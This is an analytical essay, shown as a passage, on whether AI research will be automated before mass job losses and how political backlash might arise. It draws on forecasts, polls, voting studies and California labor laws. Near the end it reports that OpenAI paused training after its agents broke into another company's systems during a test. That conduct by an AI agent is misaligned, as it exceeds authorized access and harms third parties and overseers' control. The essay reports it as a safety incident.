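On that rough calculation, Anthropic was somewhat ahead of the scenario. But METR's estimate is so uncertain that the company could have been behind it.

This success only weakly supports the rest of the story, because the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. *AI 2027* warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after that. The secrecy that delays job losses in the story also hasn't fully appeared. OpenAI shelved the release of a model in September 2026 because of its behavior in safety tests, whereas OpenBrain in the story holds Agent-2 back mainly to concentrate on its own research.

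### Scenarios in which jobs go first

Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published a very different scenario in February 2026. In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, unemployment is above 10 percent by 2028. Companies replace office workers with AI, and those workers then spend less. Other companies lose sales, cut costs by buying more AI, and lay off more people. This loop depends on company budgets and household spending, so it doesn't require AI to take over AI research first.

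Citrini presented this as a scenario rather than a prediction. For unemployment to exceed 10 percent even by the end of 2028, it would have to rise by more than six points in 25 months. It rose almost that fast in the 2008–09 recession, but that followed a financial crisis. Employers that took years to reorganize around AI could hardly cause such a fast rise on their own, though falling demand could add to it, as it does in Citrini's scenario.

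Dario Amodei's forecast is better known. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Even 10 percent unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed Americans than in November 2026, which is more than enough to count as mass displacement if AI were the cause.

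Amodei's warning about job losses doesn't imply that they would come before the automation of AI research, although people often cite him as expecting that order. According to *AI 2027*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by the time he gave the warning. AI research could therefore be automated in the same period as the job losses, and possibly earlier. Anthropic's extreme economic scenario, which also has unemployment above 10 percent, supports this possibility, since the company thinks the scenario would probably require self-improving AI.

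### The forecasts side by side

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, originally based its forecast for an automated coder on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. That length had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and the scenario assumes the doublings speed up further. In April 2025, forecaster Eli Lifland's median was 2030, three years later than in the scenario. In July 2025 the group made its median a year and a half later but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which is very fast but not clearly the further acceleration that the scenario relied on.

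The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, about a more demanding event, the arrival of AGI. To count as AGI, an AI must be better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the experts' median estimate is an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. FRI has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

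For employment, the most direct forecasts are on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines many people's predictions and updates them continuously.

| Source | Made | Event | Date or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Automated coder | March 2027 in the story; Lifland's median was 2030 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 |
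| FRI | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Change in US employment | +1% in 2027, −0.5% in 2030, −4% in 2035 |
| Amodei | May 2025 | US unemployment of 10–20% | Between 2026 and 2030 |
| Citrini | February 2026 | US unemployment above 10% | 2028, as a scenario |

The Metaculus figures are about employment, so they need some conversion. About 164 million Americans had jobs in November 2026, and 4 percent of that is 6.5 million. If the economy also needs up to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, another 4.3 million could be missing after nine years:

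> 6.5 million + (40,000 × 12 × 9) ≈ 10.8 million

The shortfall in 2035 would then be between 6.5 and 10.8 million jobs, so the median forecast is close to the 8.5 million needed for mass displacement. It could still fall well short of that threshold, because many people without jobs would retire or stop looking for work, and AI might not cause the whole decline. The forecast for 2030 is far below the threshold.

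AI might also shorten working hours. Metaculus forecasters expect the average workweek to be almost two hours shorter by 2035, or about 5 percent of a 40-hour week. They expect new graduates to fare worse, with unemployment in that group more than doubling between 2025 and 2035.

One forecaster quoted there gives photo processing as an example of why job losses might be slow. Employment in that occupation took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, even though digital cameras had already made it almost obsolete. The forecaster also expects new companies built around AI to need several years to displace older ones.

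If OpenAI meets its target and Metaculus's employment forecast is right, AI will be doing AI research in 2028 and mass displacement will come around 2035 or later, if at all. Lifland's 2030 date for an automated coder implies a shorter gap, because people might still direct the research for some time after that. The automation of AI research would probably still come first.

### Why the dates combine badly

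OpenAI's date is a goal, and companies often miss their goals. AI research counts as automated only when people have little to add, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's "automated AI researcher" would meet that standard. FRI's date is for AI that excels in every office occupation, so AI research could be automated long before then. Citrini's date comes from a scenario that Citrini does not claim is the most likely.

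A bigger problem is that forecasters expect AI to progress at different speeds. Suppose one group expects fast progress, with AI research automated in 2028 and mass job losses in 2031. Another expects slow progress, with mass job losses in 2036 and AI research automated in 2045. Someone who combines the first group's research date with the second group's job-loss date will conclude that research is automated eight years before mass job losses, even though the first group expects a gap of only three years and the second expects job losses to come first by nine.

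Combining OpenAI's target with the Metaculus forecasts risks this mistake. If AI takes over AI research in 2028, it may be vastly more capable by 2035, and a 4 percent fall in employment could be far too small. People who forecast a 4 percent fall may be giving considerable weight to futures in which OpenAI misses its target or governments slow AI down. One Metaculus forecaster mentions a possible pause as a reason for uncertainty about 2035, but still expects mass unemployment on average across the possibilities.

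A median also does not show how widely forecasts vary. The same median forecast of −4 percent could come from a group who are all fairly sure of a modest decline in employment, or from one in which a third expect employment to collapse. Mass displacement before 2030 is very unlikely on the first view but quite likely on the second.

Forecasts that date both events within a single scenario avoid mixing different futures. *AI 2027* puts some job losses first, then the automation of AI research, and mass job losses later, if at all. That order is internally consistent, but it comes from one small group with unusually short timelines. Asking a large and varied group which event they expect first, and how likely they think it is that neither happens, would be more informative.

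## Whether political reaction waits for mass job losses

By the end of 2026, with US unemployment at 4 percent, governments and AI companies had already begun to react to AI. California had passed laws about AI at work, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work over safety concerns. But the California laws don't cover AI research, and the pauses were voluntary. A much larger reaction may still depend on people losing their jobs.

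### Four possible triggers

Job losses in one visible group can be enough to provoke a political reaction, even without a rise in national unemployment. The worry that people will act too late overlooks this. English textile workers smashed machines in the Luddite risings of 1811–13 because the machines threatened their trade, as Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) recount in *Political machinery*. Today the group might be graduates who can't find a first job. There are too few of them to change the national unemployment rate much, but their parents and teachers notice.

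Fear of future job losses could also lead people who still have jobs to react politically. Other triggers have nothing to do with work, such as a cyberattack by AI systems or a data center that its neighbors oppose.

What triggers a political reaction affects what people ask for. Workers who have lost their jobs will probably want money, or rules that stop employers from replacing them. After a cyberattack, people are more likely to ask what AI companies are building and whether they can control it.

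### The case that backlash needs unemployment

Andy Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that unemployment is what would trigger a political backlash against AI. He distinguishes backlash, meaning concrete demands for punitive policies, from anxiety. In May 2026 he saw plenty of anxiety but no backlash. When Fox News asked Americans in April to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent named AI. Hall also collected the AI bills that state legislators had proposed over three years. Most of the bills about work limited surveillance or automated hiring and firing, and none prepared for displacement on the scale that AI executives predict.

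Hall's threshold of two percentage points comes from research on presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that when unemployment rises by one point, the president's party loses about one point of the vote. A two-point loss would have cost Trump the 2024 election. Hall calls the threshold arbitrary and says he is speculating. The estimates also come from periods when jobs and output mostly fell together, whereas AI could destroy jobs while the economy boomed. Hall thinks voters might then be furious at missing out on the boom.

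The threshold is an estimate of when job losses would decide an election. People might demand limits on AI well before then, or they might vote out a president without demanding any.

Some of the research Hall cites also suggests that the national unemployment rate is the wrong thing to watch. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that downturns change far more votes than the number of people they directly hurt could explain. Later work by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg suggests this is because voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. If so, a bad job market for graduates could turn their families and friends against AI while national unemployment barely moved.

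### What people say they fear

The polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 US adults online for Axios between October 1 and 26, 2026. Overall sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100 (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 30.4 percentage points on whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, according to *Американцы считают, что ИИ уничтожит рабочие места* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the poll. Optimists led by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth. Americans therefore already expect roughly the combination that Hall considers explosive, though Axios gave no margin of error.

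The LessWrong commenter was probably right that most people think their own job is safe. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27 percent of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. But people still worry about AI's effects on society. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Half of the respondents said AI was good for them personally, but 57 percent called it bad for society.

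Many of their fears have little to do with employment. In the same poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Chapman University's annual spring survey of American fears ranked AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower but still in the top 25, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

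Young adults are becoming warier of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026). In the ABC poll, 65 percent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and older. In jobs exposed to AI, employers have cut hiring most for workers in their early twenties, so this wariness may be an early reaction to losses in a visible group. The polls can't show whether young people's experience of the job market is the reason.

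Some workers also learn to fear AI by using it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that fear of job loss rises with hours of use, especially among people who use AI for the core of their job, such as programming. These workers expect displacement well before it happens. By contrast, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 British adults in which trying generative AI did not make people feel more at risk. It improved their opinion of the technology, though it also increased their support for progressive social policy. The results may differ because people learn less about their job prospects from a brief trial than from months of use at work.

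It is less clear that fear leads to political demands. Anton Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that anxiety about job loss usually drives politics more than job loss itself. But anxiety can also make people withdraw. Researchers in Munich and Vienna analyzed a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of those countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, according to LMU Munich. The researchers then ran experiments in Britain and the United States. People told that AI replaces workers reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in decisions about AI than people told that it creates jobs.

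Strong public fear of automation has led to little political action before. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew survey in which 72 percent of Americans feared a future where machines do more human jobs, and 85 percent favored restricting machines to hazardous work. Congress never came close to passing such a restriction.

### How industrial robots changed votes

Elections are a better test than polls because they show what people did. In *We Were The Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They treated a region as highly exposed if many of its people had worked in industries that later installed a lot of robots. Firms buy more robots in good times, which could distort the comparison, so they predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other European countries.

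They found that radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote where exposure was one standard deviation higher, an increase of nearly a third over the parties' average share of 5.7 percent. In a later paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), the same researchers compared individuals. People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University. The link remained after the researchers accounted for other causes of radical-right support, including nativism and globalization.

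Frey and colleagues found something similar in the United States. Between 2012 and 2016, the Republican share of the vote rose more in places where exposure to robots had grown more, even after they accounted for trade and offshoring. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. She would have won the Electoral College by 278 votes to 260, according to Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018). Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, however, so many small influences could have changed the outcome.

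These studies are evidence against a national threshold. US unemployment fell from nearly 8 percent to below 5 percent between the two elections. In Europe, Anelli and colleagues compared regions only within the same country and year, so a rise in national unemployment can't explain the difference.

But the voter reaction to robots did not lead to limits on robots. Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left-wing parties, although these parties usually promise more help to people who lose out. They cite research in which people asked for protection from foreign trade even when technology had caused the job losses. In another experiment they cite, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when automation was the reason for the layoffs. People who lose their jobs to AI might likewise vote for tariffs or less immigration, neither of which would slow AI research much.

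Office workers may also react differently from factory workers. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Western Europe, found that workers more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Many of these workers are well paid and perhaps expected to gain from AI. The finding somewhat supports Hall's view, because exposure alone had not turned these workers against the system.

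### What moved politics and companies in 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act on September 30, 2026, after vetoing an earlier version in October 2025. The act bars employers from relying solely on AI to dismiss or discipline someone. If they rely mainly on AI, a person must check the decision against other evidence, such as personnel files, and the worker must receive written notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that a related law requires employers to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff.

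Legislators have therefore passed labor laws on AI before mass job losses, but these laws do little to prevent them. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* points out that the laws mostly concern employers who use AI to start job cuts or monitor staff, rather than those who replace staff with it. A company could still dismiss 500 bookkeepers and give their work to AI if a manager made the decision and the company disclosed the reason. Hall had already found laws like these in state legislatures, so they don't refute his claim that the real backlash has yet to come.

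The disclosure rule could matter more than it seems to. Hall thinks a backlash requires both a rise in unemployment and a public that blames AI, and official notices would make AI easier to blame. But the notices would not cover jobs that employers stop filling.

Politicians elsewhere mostly want more AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used language models to find the speeches about AI and work and to classify the responses that speakers proposed:

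| Proposed response | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Support for adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment insurance | 2.3% |

Parties rarely called for compensation, which would be the natural response to job losses that had already happened. This suggests that they aren't waiting for losses before they react. But even in 2026, less than 1 percent of all speeches were about AI and work. Only the radical left mainly wanted restrictions. Radical-right parties supported adoption, although they had gained votes from earlier automation.

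Safety concerns affected AI research more directly. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks over the summer after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped some outside security tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

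Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman agreed, and both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In November, after METR's assessment, Anthropic also promised to analyze its pace itself.

Layoffs prompted none of this, which supports yams's view that an alarming accident could lead to limits on AI. But the companies mostly restricted themselves, and they can reverse those decisions. The federal government has added little pressure. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. His September agreement with six technology companies makes them responsible for the safety of their own AI and is only "morally binding", according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

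Public anger may first affect AI research through opposition to data centers. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to the ABC poll, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Hall cites the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that much of this opposition is ordinary resistance to local construction. Even so, it could limit the computing power available for AI research.

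### How much time each order leaves

If mass job losses come first, the reaction could begin well before unemployment has risen by five percentage points. Suppose it rises steadily by that much over two years. It would pass Hall's two-point threshold after about 10 months:

> 2 ÷ 5 × 24 months ≈ 10 months

Laws then take time. The No Robo Bosses Act takes effect on July 1, 2027, about 21 months after Newsom vetoed the earlier version. If a law limiting AI research took equally long from the moment the backlash began, it would arrive after unemployment had already risen by five points:

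> 10 + 21 − 24 = 7 months later

For the law to take effect in time, job losses would therefore have to reach that level at least seven months before AI research is automated. Legislators can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed a huge pandemic relief law within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency. But agreeing to send people money is easier than agreeing on which AI research to ban.

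The first demands would probably be about layoffs. Hall expects calls for bans on AI in some industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, much higher taxes, and some intervention against the largest AI companies. Only the taxes and the intervention would clearly affect research. A consent rule might change nothing inside AI companies, because their researchers are already willingly automating their own work.

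Unions, which campaigned for the California laws, might also be weaker by the time mass job losses arrive. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) found that union membership fell in the Western European regions most exposed to industrial robots. Workers may find it easier to organize against AI before it takes their jobs.

If AI research is automated first, a reaction to mass unemployment would come too late to prevent that automation, but it might still come in time to limit what follows. There would be no time for ordinary legislation if the takeoff lasted a few months, but plenty if shortages of computing power stretched it over many years. In the fast case, any public demand for limits would have to come from fear or from safety incidents, as it does after the leaked memo in *AI 2027*. Such a reaction would at least be more likely to target frontier research than one that began with layoffs.

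### How an early reaction could change the order

Rules that protect jobs could make it more likely that AI research is automated first. They lengthen the adoption lag for ordinary work and leave AI companies free to use their models internally. With the lags of four years and three months used earlier, ordinary jobs needed a head start of 45 months. A law that delayed other employers by another year would raise this to:

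> 60 − 3 = 57 months

By preventing layoffs, such a law would also remove one of the main reasons people might demand limits on AI research. The public could therefore be calmer just as that research was becoming most dangerous. This is a serious objection to relying on labor law to slow AI, though it isn't a reason to leave workers unprotected.

The effect might be smaller than this suggests, because employers who could replace fewer people would buy less AI, leaving AI companies with less money for computing power. But investors could make up the difference, and AI companies could do research with the computing power that customers didn't use.

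Government subsidies for AI adoption have the opposite effect. They shorten the lag before AI is used in ordinary work and bring job losses forward, which makes those losses more likely to come before the automation of AI research. If the speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied are a good guide to policy, this is the more common kind of early reaction.

Pauses in training also make it more likely that job losses come first, because employers can keep adopting existing models while work on better ones stops. The pauses of 2026 were probably too limited to change the order. According to METR, Anthropic's models were still improving at about double the earlier pace in October, weeks after the company disclosed its pause. Competitors can also keep training models while one company pauses. An industry-wide pause of a year or more could make a difference, but only if it covered the models that companies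 use in their own research as well as those they sell.
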